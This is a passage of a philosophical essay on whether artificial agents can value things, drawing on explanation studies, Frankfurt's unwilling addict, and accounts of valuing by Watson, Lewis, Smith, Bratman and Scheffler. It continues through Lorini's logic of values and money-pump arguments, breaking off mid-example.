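People can like an explanation that does not help them judge a machine correctly. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested the two separately. He analysed responses from 104 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations of why the system did one thing rather than another, and the third received none.

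People trusted both systems more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones, but neither kind changed trust significantly compared with no explanation.

At the end, all the participants compared the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario. They preferred the contrastive one in two of the pancake robot's scenarios, and the full one in the third and in the drone's first scenario. In the third pancake scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than tossing it, and so left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that someone who had never expected the robot to toss it would have found this explanation irrelevant.

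In the two scenarios where people preferred full explanations, those explanations also had the worst results compared with no explanation. People who received them were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff speculates that the explanations were too long or complex. He did not compare explanations with and without valuings, so the experiment does not show that valuings reduce confidence. But it does show that an explanation's popularity, which is mainly what the earlier surveys measured, is a poor guide to its effect.

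### Explaining robots and explaining people

Winikoff and colleagues chose beliefs and desires for their explanations partly because people already use these concepts to explain what robots do. They cite two studies, including one from 2019 in which de Graaf and Malle analysed people's explanations of robots' behaviour, looking for the mental states that the wording implied.

The other study, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017), showed 90 Swedish university students pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of them and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Both groups read captions describing the same eight behaviours, such as mopping the floor, burning a cake and lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and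 then how plausibly each of seven types of cause explained it.

The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot on a seven-point scale. Thellman and colleagues also report that the ratings of causes were similar in 46 out of 58 cases, though seven causes for each of eight behaviours would give only 56. Of the 12 significant differences, nine concerned goals and dispositions. For example, the students found it more plausible that the robot had burned the cake because of a conscious goal than that the woman had, although both average ratings were low (2.3 and 1.4).

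In five of the eight cases, the students rated a disposition as a less plausible cause of the robot's behaviour than of the woman's. When Ellis made a fantastic cake, the average ratings were 3.3 for the robot and 4.3 for the woman. Of the seven causes, dispositions are the closest to lasting values, so people may be more willing to credit a robot with goals than with values. But the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean a personality trait, and Thellman and colleagues suggest the students may just have been reluctant to attribute a personality to a robot. The questionnaire did not list valuing itself as a cause.

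We also can't infer from these ratings that the students thought the robot had a mind. One caption describes Ellis as happy to be in the kitchen, so students had to rate possible causes of the robot's happiness whether or not they believed it could be happy. Thellman and colleagues compare this with watching a cartoon. A viewer understands that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks for trying to steal his pancakes, without believing that Donald exists.

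The comparison draws on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them. A person playing against a chess computer may do best by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move, since the program is too complicated to follow step by step. The prediction can succeed whether or not the player believes the computer has a mind. Datteri (2025) observes that few studies of human-robot interaction try to find out whether people believe that robots really have minds.

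### Do ordinary explanations cite inner causes?

If a user literally means that SAM bought the ticket because it values speed, what she is claiming depends on what such explanations mean. Many philosophers and psychologists follow Davidson in holding that an everyday explanation by belief cites an inner cause, a state or event in the mind that helped produce the action. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that nobody has shown this. He prefers Gilbert Ryle's view that attributing a belief to someone describes a pattern in how she lives.

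Curry gives the example of his niece, who freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong. He explains this by her belief that her mother loves her unconditionally. On Ryle's view, the explanation places the confession in a pattern: she tells her mother about everything important, feels safe with her and expects to be forgiven. It need not refer to any part of a mechanism inside her. Similarly, we can explain why a window broke by saying that a stone hit it or that the glass was brittle. Brittleness is the glass's tendency to shatter when something hits it, not another event alongside the impact.

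Curry accepts that actions depend on beliefs, in the sense that the niece would not have confessed if she had not believed what she did. What he disputes is that ordinary speakers also think of the belief as producing the confession. He offers two main kinds of evidence:

- Malle's research shows that people explain intentional actions differently from accidents. For an accident, they say what produced it. For an intentional action, they give the reasons that made sense of it from the agent's point of view.
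- The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that when an outcome depended on two people's intentional actions, participants gave the two similar ratings as causes, even though only one was connected to the outcome by a physical process. Dependence seemed to be enough.

This evidence is less direct than Curry needs. Lombrozo's participants judged whether a person had caused an outcome, not whether a belief had caused the person's action. Malle himself thinks people see reasons as bringing about the decision to act, though Curry replies that Malle's data do not establish this. Curry mainly argues that Ryle's view explains the same findings with one fewer assumption. He concedes that Davidson's conclusion may still be true.

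Ryle's view also has to deal with Davidson's argument about people who have two reasons for an action but act on only one, like the man entering the café. Curry answers such cases by saying that we have not described the action fully enough. In his example, walking to the fridge hungrily and walking to it gluttonously are different actions, even if they look the same on film, and each belongs to a different pattern. But if the man would have gone in for either reason alone, both patterns fit him, and it is hard to see what could make one description of his walk the right one, except something going on in him at the time.

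Curry writes about belief, but his argument extends naturally to valuing, and the two views then give different verdicts on programs. Consider three ways to build an agent that goes to the shop and reports that it prefers good coffee:

- An agent that uses the first plan in its file fails on both views. It has no inner preference for good coffee, and it would keep going to the shop if the coffee there became bad.
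- A lookup table that gives the right choice for every situation fails if the report must cite an inner preference. If the report only describes a pattern of choices, it is true.
- The coffee agent's ordering is an inner state that produces its choices, so it passes Davidson's test. It does less well on Ryle's, because the patterns he had in mind include feelings as well as actions, and the agent is never disappointed by a bad cup.

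Ryle's view is therefore not more generous to machines in every respect. The discussion of the depressed partner is the place to ask which of the two views is right about valuing itself, as opposed to talk about valuing.

The participants in the SAM survey could not have applied either test. They knew of only one purchase, so they couldn't tell whether it fitted a pattern, and SAM had no code to inspect because it existed only in the questionnaire. Even the believability rating was about people, since Winikoff and Sidorenko defined a believable explanation as one that participants could imagine a human giving. A designer can use the rankings to decide what an explanation should contain. But participants would have had no reason to rank the sentences differently if a real assistant had picked the bus at random and made up those reasons afterwards.

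## The unwilling addict and the difference between valuing and wanting

Harry Frankfurt introduced the unwilling addict in a 1971 paper, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982). The addict hates his addiction to a drug and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but he gives in whenever the craving returns. He wants the drug, but he doesn't value taking it, in an ordinary sense of "value".

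Suppose a belief-desire-intention program models the man with one store of desires and a number for the strength of each. His desire to take the drug has a strength of 9 and his desire to abstain a strength of 6, so the program predicts that he will take it. The prediction is correct, but the same numbers could describe someone who wants to see two films and goes to the one that appeals to him more. Unlike the filmgoer, the addict objects to his stronger desire, and nothing in the store represents that objection. The coffee agent has the same limitation, because it always acts on the option it ranks first and so can't rank abstaining first and buy coffee anyway.

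### Frankfurt's three addicts

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone has a second-order volition if he wants a particular desire to be his will. The unwilling addict has conflicting first-order desires to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. Frankfurt thinks that in wanting this, the addict sides with the desire to refrain, and can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

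Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to desire the drug, but he doesn't want that desire to move him to take it.

Two further addicts have the same physical condition as the unwilling one:

- The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may both want the drug and want to refrain, and he may reason carefully about how to get it, but he does not care which desire wins.
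- The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

The coffee agent is a wanton by this standard, since it reasons about how to get coffee but has no attitude towards that goal. Frankfurt thinks all animals and very young children are wantons too.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do and keep a written record called a memory stream. It suggests that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in this record that begins "You desire that". A designer could easily add a sentence saying that the agent desires not to act on its desire for coffee, which would seem to give it a second-order desire. But if the agent never used the sentence when its goals conflicted, it would not have a volition, just as a man would not gain one by copying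 the sentence into his diary without meaning it.

The willing addict also complicates the test of whether an agent's valuing something grounds its action. He would take the drug even if he hated it, so his choice does not seem to depend on his volition. But Frankfurt thinks that the desire moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to, and that he may therefore be morally responsible for taking the drug. When an action has two sufficient causes, it would still happen if either were removed. An agent's valuing could therefore help to produce an action that the agent would have performed without it.

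Real addicts may have more control than the unwilling addict in Frankfurt's example. Holton and Berridge (2014) accept that the desire for a drug takes on a life of its own, with a particular intensity. They add that people who can't control their brain's dopamine system may still be able to control how it influences what they do. But Frankfurt's example still works if the addict could resist the craving, because it requires only that he give in to a desire he rejects.

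### Why a higher-order desire should count for more

Frankfurt was explaining free will, and he says that second-order volitions express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A person can form them capriciously. To explain valuing with them, we would need a reason to think that the addict's second-order volition represents his point of view better than his craving does.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argues that being of a higher order is not such a reason. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it only adds another competing desire to the conflict. In the numerical model, suppose the volition supports abstaining. If it has a strength of 2, the total for abstaining is 8, and the man still takes the drug. If it has a strength of 4, the total is 10, and he abstains. The stronger side wins in both cases, which doesn't explain why the volition should represent him.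 He might be a wanton about his volitions and not care whether they prevail.

One could add a third-order desire in favour of the volition, but the same question would arise about that desire. Frankfurt replies that a person can end the series without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If somebody asks whether he wants to want this, he can answer that the question is settled. His decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so he doesn't need to form a desire at each one.

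Watson finds this reply either arbitrary or self-defeating. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go on to the next level, the man could have stopped at any level. If the commitment itself makes the desire his own, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because people can commit directly to an action, such as giving up a drug.

Frankfurt later added that the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire. In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith explain being satisfied with a desire as having no still higher-order aversion to it. A program could meet this condition too easily. If it can represent only two levels of desire, it has no third-order aversions, so it is automatically satisfied with whatever second-order desires its designers gave it.

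A program could also acquire second-order volitions just by planning ahead. Suppose the coffee agent also wants to save money, and predicts that its goal of getting coffee will be the stronger one by three o'clock. In the morning it wants that goal not to move it, because coffee costs money. At three o'clock it wants the goal of saving money not to move it, because it would then go without coffee. Each goal generates second-order desires in its own favour, so these desires give us no more reason to say that the agent values one than the other. The addict's case is not symmetrical, because he rejects the craving even while he gives in to it.

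Sayre-McCord and Smith raise a different problem, about what makes a desire someone's own. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink did not move her, yet the desire may be so central to her life that it would be disingenuous to disown it. They propose that a belief or desire is a person's own if it is stable enough to be characteristic of her. By that standard, an addict's lasting craving can be as much her own as anything else is. She may still not value the drug, so we can't find out what she values by asking which desires are really hers.

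### Judging what is worth doing

Watson proposes instead that valuing something means thinking it good or worthwhile. He contrasts two traditional views of reason. In the one he associates with David Hume, people use reason to work out how to satisfy their desires, but not to judge which things are worth desiring. In the one he takes from Plato, they also use reason to judge what is good, and these judgements themselves motivate them. Hunger and anger arise whether or not a person judges that there is anything good about eating food or attacking someone, so they can conflict with his judgement.

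He describes the two sources as parts of two systems. A person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations that, together with his factual beliefs, produces judgements about what it is best for him to do, all things considered. His *motivational system* is the set of considerations that move him to act. The two mostly overlap, because valuing something involves wanting it in the appropriate circumstances. They conflict in the addict, who judges it best to abstain but takes the drug.

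A person may value what he desires less than the alternative, or not value it at all. Watson's example of the second case is a woman who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath but sees no value in doing so. A man who chooses celibacy as the more fulfilling life may still regard giving up sex as a loss, whereas a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil sees no loss in it. One addict might value the drug's pleasures but value his health more, while another sees nothing good in the drug. A program with a single store of desires would contain a positive number for the drug in both cases. A program with separate systems for motivation and value could represent the second addict by giving the drug a high number for motivation and zero for value.

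Watson concedes that it is hard to say exactly what valuing is. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life. Few people have a complete life plan, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and standards they would defend. He requires calm because a strong desire can temporarily change what someone is inclined to call good. An addict who says during a craving that one more dose would be worthwhile, but denies it before and after, has not shown that he values the dose.

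On this account, using evaluative language and feeling guilty are not enough for valuing. Watson describes someone whose upbringing taught him to avoid divorce in all cases. He may go on calling divorce wicked, and feel guilty about it, while seeing no justification for staying married. He is averse to divorce without valuing staying married. A program that outputs "I prefer good coffee" could similarly be repeating a phrase from its training or code.

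*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes a program that stores values and desires separately. Lowering a setting called the degree of morality raises the priority of its desires relative to its values. But the program then treats the desires as one more set of values and plans from the combined ranking. With a low setting, it can put its desires ahead of its values, as the addict does, but it does not judge that it should have acted differently. To model the addict, a designer could run the planner twice, first with the values on top to produce a judgement, then with the desires on top to produce an action. The judgement would also have to be able to influence the action, since Watson says that an alleged evaluation that never inclined someone to act would not really be his.

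The addict's valuing meets this condition because, although it does not stop him from taking the drug, it leads him to throw away his supply, ask his friends for help and look for treatment. A coffee program might similarly set itself a spending limit overnight, when its goal of getting coffee is weak. As the symmetrical case showed, such a precaution could come from an ordinary conflict between goals. Better evidence of valuing would be that the program still judged the purchase a mistake while it was buying the coffee at three o'clock.

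Watson later doubted part of his own account. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), he pointed out that people can wholeheartedly embrace something they don't judge best. For example, a student might go dancing the night before an exam because it is thrilling. She isn't compelled, isn't deceiving herself, and has no wish to be moved by some other desire. If she endorses going, then endorsing something is not the same as judging it best.

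One reply is that the student does value dancing, because she sees something good in it, even though she values passing the exam more. That seems right, but it gives up the idea that a person's all-things-considered judgement always shows where she stands. According to Metapsychology's review of *Agency and Answerability*, a collection of Watson's essays, he later distinguished what a person values or endorses from what she cares about, and from motives whose force depends on neither. Frankfurt objected that even this was too evaluative, since people do not always need to assess their desires. The doubt therefore counts against using judgement to explain every case of wholehearted action, but not against the difference between valuing and wanting, which the addict still illustrates.

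### Desiring to desire, or believing something about desire

The philosopher David Lewis treats valuing as a kind of desire. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) argues roughly that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. The addict desires his high but does not desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. He may desire to desire an ordinary, sober state of mind, in which case he values that.

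A program could satisfy Lewis's definition with a first-order store of goals and a second-order store about what those goals should be. Unlike Frankfurt's account, Lewis's does not require the program to want a goal to guide its actions. This makes the definition simpler, but it gives an odd result for the doctor who wants to experience a craving. He desires to desire the drug, so he would count as valuing it, though he sees nothing good in taking it and makes sure that he can't.

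A defender of Lewis could count a desire as valuing only if the person wants to have it for its own sake. This would exclude the doctor, who wants his craving as a means to helping patients. But it may exclude too much, since a woman who values exercise might want to desire it only because the desire would make it easier to get out of bed and run. She seems to value exercise because of what she thinks of running, rather than what she thinks of the desire to run.

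Lewis prefers desires to beliefs because he thinks there is a conceptual connection between value and motivation. A person might believe that something is valuable without being moved by it, whereas a desire is already a favourable attitude. He also has a mathematical argument against identifying desires with beliefs, which is relevant to the agent whose valuing is a belief about what is good. But his account inherits the problem about authority, because if valuing is a second-order desire, it is unclear why third-order desires don't count instead.

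Michael Smith avoids that problem by treating valuing as a belief. In *Valuing: Desiring or Believing?* (1992), he argued that valuing something is believing that one would want it if one were fully rational, which means roughly being well informed and reasoning without mistakes. The addict believes that he would want to abstain if he were fully rational. This belief has a kind of authority over the craving that does not depend on strength, because it is about what he would want after correcting his desires.

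A belief alone does not guarantee that the addict has any desire to abstain. Smith replies that someone who believes he would want something if he were fully rational, but does not want it, is irrational by his own standards. The belief therefore puts him under rational pressure to acquire the desire, even if he sometimes fails to.

To have a belief about what it would want if it were rational, a program would need a model of how its own desires would change if it knew more and reasoned better. SAM's belief is about what its user cares about now, not what SAM itself would want after such a change. The coffee agent could have the belief, but only trivially. Its designers fixed its ordering, so no information or reasoning would change it, and the belief would only repeat what the agent already wants.

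### Policies about what to treat as a reason

Bratman's later account uses the idea that people make plans and stick to them. In *Valuing and the Will* (2000), he treats valuing as a policy about how much weight to give things in deliberation. Policies are general intentions, such as an intention to have only one glass of wine with dinner. In the basic version, given in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), a person values something if he has a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the practical reasoning that moves him to act.

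The unwilling addict might have a policy of treating his health as a reason and giving no weight to his craving. He often fails to follow this policy, but he can still have it, just as someone can intend to finish a paper and still spend the afternoon playing basketball.

Bratman separates valuing something from judging it good, because people judge many more things good than they make room for in their lives. An office worker may think gardening and the violin are both worthwhile, but treat only the violin as a reason when she plans her evenings. She values both on Watson's definition but only the violin on Bratman's, which is closer to how most people would describe her.

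He also answers the question about authority. A policy helps organise a person's thought and action over time, and connects what they do today with what they did last month and will do next year. On a view that goes back to John Locke, these connections are part of what makes someone the same person over time. A craving does not organise a life in this way just by being strong, so policies have a better claim to represent where a person stands.

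The wine drinker values productive evenings and knows that a second glass would spoil one. At dinner, with the glass in front of her, she briefly values having it just this once. Bratman treats this as a commitment about a single piece of reasoning, with less authority than her general policy. He adds that she knows she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, so keeping to the policy can be rational even though she ranks the wine higher at that moment. An addict who decides during a craving that one last dose is justified is in the same position.

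Bratman's account requires fewer additions to belief-desire-intention programs than the others, because these programs already store intentions. The agent would need intentions about its deliberation as well as its actions. For example, it might adopt a policy of giving weight to the quality of coffee and ignoring how near the shop is. The meal robot's weights have a similar effect, but the designers set them as numbers in a formula. They would become policies only if the robot could adopt, keep and reconsider them as it does its plans.

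A policy may seem alien to the person who holds it. Suppose a man plans his weekends by his late father's rule that rest needs a justification, although he now sees no merit in the rule. Sayre-McCord and Smith use this possibility to pose a dilemma for Bratman. If someone can have a policy of treating a desire as providing a reason while believing that it provides none, the policy doesn't seem to make the desire his own in any important way. If he can't, having the policy amounts to judging that the desire provides a reason, and Watson was right to make judgement essential.

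Bratman can reply that there is no further self to whom the policy might be alien. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017), he rejects the idea of a little person in the head who stands back from the agent's attitudes and controls them. A person's practical standpoint consists of his plans and policies, if they are coherent enough to settle where he stands. The father's rule might be alien because it clashes with the man's other policies, such as giving weight to his family's wish to see him relaxed. If nothing in his plans opposed the rule, it would be part of his standpoint.

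The reply explains some cases, but not that of a man whose policies are consistent but who thinks there is nothing to be said for any of them. It would be odd to say that he valued what his policies favoured. Such a man is hard to imagine, but a program could easily be like this. A program that followed a consistent set of policies about coffee, and represented nothing as good or bad, would meet Bratman's basic definition of valuing but not Watson's.

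### Does valuing require feelings?

Frankfurt, Watson, Lewis, Smith and Bratman define valuing, or the attitude that others have used to explain it, without mentioning feelings. Samuel Scheffler, another American philosopher, does mention them. In his essay *Valuing*, he argues that a person who values something typically has four things:

- a belief that it is good or worthy;
- a susceptibility to various emotions about it, depending on what happens to it;
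- a disposition to regard those emotions as appropriate;
- a disposition to treat certain facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

The unwilling addict can meet all four conditions with respect to staying sober. He believes it is worthwhile, he feels relief when he manages it and shame when he doesn't, he thinks these feelings are fitting, and he counts his sobriety as a reason to avoid certain friends.

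The unwilling addict probably has strong feelings about the drug too. Wonderly notes in *Attachment, Addiction, and Vices of Valuing* that addicts often report intense longing for a drug, bliss on getting it and dejection when they go without it for too long. Emotional susceptibility therefore can't distinguish valuing from wanting. In Scheffler's account, the other conditions must distinguish them, since the addict does not believe the drug is worthy of his longing or think the longing appropriate.

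The emotions have a different role. They distinguish valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. We would doubt that a man valued a friendship if he would not be at all sorry to see it end, even if he said he valued it and agreed that it was a good one. Bratman uses policies rather than emotions to draw the same distinction, so emotion is not the only way to explain why people don't value everything they believe is valuable.

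Scheffler's defenders can point to cases where nothing is left to decide. If the friend dies, the man can no longer act on a policy about how to treat her, but his grief shows that he still values her. A program that values something only by giving it weight in deliberation would have nothing corresponding to grief. This is a good reason to think that valuing involves more than choosing, but it is harder to establish that the extra element has to be a feeling. Watson's celibate regards his choice as involving a loss, and a program could also record a loss that it can do nothing about, keep returning to it, and interrupt its other plans because of it. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that artificial systems could have states that influence their attention in the way desires influence ours.

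The friendship example is also somewhat less convincing outside the human case. People generally feel sorrow about losing what matters to them, so a man's indifference to losing a friend is evidence that the friend doesn't matter to him. A program without feelings would be indifferent to everything, so its lack of sorrow would not distinguish what it values from what it doesn't. We would have to look at its judgements, policies and choices instead. Scheffler has therefore argued that emotion is part of how people value things, but the claim that nothing without emotions could value anything needs a separate argument. Malle excludes such programs more directly by requiring affect, but he assumes this requirement without defending it.

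On Watson's account, by contrast, an agent can value things without having any cravings to overcome. He writes that God, as traditionally conceived, would be the only completely free agent, because all of God's motivation would come from judgement and none from appetite. But he also thinks that people value some activities only because they have the appetites that go with them, and that someone who had never felt hungry could not fully understand the value of dining. A program without appetites might then value honesty or thrift, but understand only second-hand, at best, why anyone values good coffee.

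Philosophers have also excluded machines for reasons unrelated to emotion. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that things matter to agents in a strong, original sense, whereas a payroll computer has a purpose only because people use it for one. *Beyond Personhood* extends this to current AI, arguing that purpose is independent of capability, so making a system more capable does not give it purposes of its own.

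The payroll computer is a convincing example, but it does not show that a purpose supplied by somebody else can never become the agent's own. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and says that both people may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. Watson is less comfortable with such cases, and in his introduction to *Free Will* he says that brainwashing is a problem for Frankfurt's account and admits that it is equally a problem for his own. A theory of valuing may well need to distinguish brainwashing from education. If it does, we must also decide which of the two a program's design resembles, and the fact that the program has designers does not settle that.

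Whether a program can value anything is a separate question from whether it would be bad for its desires to be frustrated. On the second question, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports that some people think satisfying desires matters morally only for conscious beings, while others think it matters for non-conscious ones too. A program could meet Watson's or Bratman's conditions for valuing even if frustrating its desires did not matter to anyone.

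Much of the disagreement about feelings comes from using "valuing" for two attitudes that usually go together in adults. A dog likes its walks and is miserable without them, so it values them in Malle's sense. But it has no policies about its reasoning and no view about which of its desires should move it, so Frankfurt would call it a wanton and Bratman's definition would not apply to it. An artificial agent could have judgements and policies that govern its desires but enjoy nothing. The coffee agent has neither attitude. To value something in the sense that does not require feelings, it would need a standard by which it could judge its goal of getting coffee to be a mistake, and that judgement would have to affect what it did.

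## A party host with conflicting values

The unwilling addict's values conflict with a craving, but values can also conflict with one another, so even an agent without cravings may be unable to act on everything it values. In *A Logic of Evaluation*, Lorini (2021) describes Mary, who is organising a party. Her dear friends Ann and Bob have recently split up. Mary values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, because excluding either would be unfair. But meeting at the party would embarrass them both and might spoil the evening for the other guests, so she does not value inviting both.

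The example comes from a logic for artificial agents with values such as fairness. The logic describes how an agent's values and knowledge determine its preferences. It leaves out desires, so any difficulty Mary has in choosing comes from her values.

### Why values need not combine under "and"

If Mary knows that Ann is free on Saturday and knows that Bob is free on Saturday, then in Lorini's logic she also knows that both are free. Values work differently. The logic allows all three of these statements to be true together, where V means "Mary values":

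- V(inviting Ann)
- V(inviting Bob)
- not V(inviting Ann and inviting Bob)

This is possible because the logic treats each value as a set of situations. Mary's value of inviting Ann is the set of situations in which she invites Ann, and her values are a list of such sets. The situations in which she invites both friends are the overlap between two sets on the list, but that overlap need not be on the list.

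Values need not combine under "or" either. A doctor in intensive care values saving her first patient and also values saving her second. She doesn't value saving one or the other, because she wants to save both, even if she knows she lacks the equipment to do so. Someone can also value a combination without valuing its parts. Lorini imagines a person who thinks children should return to school during an epidemic with masks and social distancing, but not that they should return regardless.

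The logic does impose one condition on values. If an agent knows that two things are true in exactly the same situations, it values both or neither. Suppose Mary knows that her dog will bark during the party if she invites Ann and will otherwise keep quiet. Then, in this logic, she values the barking. Lorini intends the condition for an ideally rational agent with unlimited resources. It does no harm when Mary is choosing, since she can't have Ann without the barking, but it makes a value less like an attitude. Davidson's man would not have wanted to alert the prowler even if he had known that turning on the light would do it.

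### From values to preferences

Lorini derives an agent's preferences from its values. One situation is at least as good as another exactly when it satisfies every value that the other satisfies. A situation is ideal for the agent if it satisfies all of the agent's values.

With only the two values in Lorini's example, this rule makes inviting both friends ideal, because it satisfies both values. Mary doesn't value inviting both, but that makes no difference to the ranking, which depends only on the values she has. To represent her reason for keeping the two apart, we have to add a third value, avoiding an awkward meeting. This extension is not in Lorini's paper. Mary's options then look like this:

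| Mary invites | Inviting Ann | Inviting Bob | Avoiding an awkward meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Satisfied | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Ann alone | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Bob alone | Not satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Neither | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

Inviting Ann alone is better than inviting neither guest because it satisfies the same value and one more. Inviting Bob alone is better than inviting neither for the same reason. No other pair of options can be ranked. Inviting Ann alone and inviting Bob alone each satisfy a value that the other does not. Inviting both satisfies two values but fails the one that every other option satisfies.

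In Lorini's terms, an agent can rationally choose any option that no other option beats. Mary can therefore rationally invite both Ann and Bob, only Ann, or only Bob. Her values rule out only the option of inviting neither.

Under the rule, adding the third value removed Mary's preference for inviting both friends over inviting one, and she now has no preference between these options. A new value can break a tie between options that satisfied exactly the same values, but it can never settle a conflict between options that each satisfied a value the other did not. Suppose Mary also values live music, and Ann plays the guitar. Inviting only Ann now satisfies three values and inviting only Bob satisfies two, but inviting only Ann still fails the value of inviting Bob, so Mary still can't rank the two.

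A new belief can settle the conflict. If Mary learns that Ann and Bob are friends again, inviting both satisfies all three values and becomes her only rational choice. Lorini proves that an agent has exactly one candidate choice whenever it considers an ideal situation possible. In one example, an obstacle blocks two robots' way to a battery charger. Each robot values keeping its battery charged and not exploiting the other by leaving it to do the work. The robots can satisfy both values by clearing the obstacle together, so helping is the only rational choice for each.

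### What selects among the three options

Mary could give her values weights. Suppose inviting each friend counts for 3 and avoiding an awkward meeting counts for 4. Then inviting both scores 6, inviting only Ann or only Bob scores 7, and inviting neither scores 4. If avoiding the meeting counts for only 2, inviting both scores 6 and inviting just one scores 5. Mary can therefore use weights to choose between inviting one friend and inviting both, but not to choose which one to invite, unless she cares more about inviting one of them than the other.

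Lorini leaves weights to future work, along with a simpler method that counts how many values each option satisfies. Counting produces a three-way tie, since inviting both, Ann alone and Bob alone each satisfy two values. But the result depends on how someone writes the list, even if the party and Mary's concerns stay the same. If we split the third value into sparing Ann and Bob embarrassment and sparing the other guests embarrassment, inviting Ann or Bob alone satisfies three values, while inviting both still satisfies two.

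Weights also need a source beyond the list of values. Lorini's rule ranks one option above another only when every set of positive weights would do the same, so it already gives every ranking that the list alone supports. If Mary cares more about the atmosphere than about either invitation, the weights describe something about her that the list left out. But if a programmer adds weights to an artificial host just to make it produce an answer, the programmer's numbers determine which guest it invites.

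Alternatively, Mary could pick arbitrarily. Tossing a coin would even suit her concern with fairness, because it gives Ann and Bob the same chance. Once she has picked, her intention keeps the matter settled, as it does for someone choosing between two equally good cafés, and she can order the food.

If she picks Ann and someone asks why, she can answer that Ann is a dear friend. This explains why she invited Ann rather than nobody, but not why she chose Ann over Bob, since she values Bob's friendship just as much. The coffee agent's explanation function would wrongly report that she preferred Ann alone to Bob alone.

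### When preferences yield a utility function

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. Two of the conditions for having one concern how preferences fit together:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent finds one option at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, it finds the first at least as good as the third.

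Mary's preferences are transitive, because if one option satisfies everything a second does, and the second satisfies everything a third does, then the first satisfies everything the third does. But her preferences are not complete.

Mary has what philosophers call a preferential gap between inviting Ann alone and inviting Bob alone, which is different from being indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) explains how to tell the two apart. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Similarly, the live music makes inviting Ann alone better than it was, but not better than inviting Bob alone.

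No assignment of numbers can represent this gap. Since Mary prefers neither Ann alone nor Bob alone, the two would need the same number. Ann alone with music is better than Ann alone without music, so it would need a higher number than either of them. But then Mary would prefer Ann with music to Bob, and she doesn't.

An agent's preferences must meet more conditions if the numbers are also to guide choices between risky options. According to a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences between lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse a preference between them. If Mary prefers inviting Ann alone to inviting neither, she should also prefer a coin toss between Ann alone and Bob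 alone to a coin toss between neither and Bob alone. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed, however good or bad the outcome is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists one more condition, reduction, which requires that only the overall probabilities matter when a lottery has several stages.

Mary's gap may also have a different explanation. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law and wants to judge neither at least as good as the other. Her preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what they are. Similarly, Mary may have no weights at all, or it may be unsettled which weights she has. Gustafsson argues that this difference is crucial to the standard argument for transitivity, which relies on money pumps.

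### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, which is less prestigious and pays only slightly more. For the same reason, she prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays much more.

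The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. She pays once to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, again to swap that for the associate post, and a third time to get the full professorship back. She has lost $60 and has the job she started with, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

An academic who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this. She would see that accepting the associate post leads back to the full professorship, which she likes less than the assistant post. So she would stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to the original one.

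Gustafsson therefore describes a version that works even on someone who looks ahead. With the same contracts, the dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

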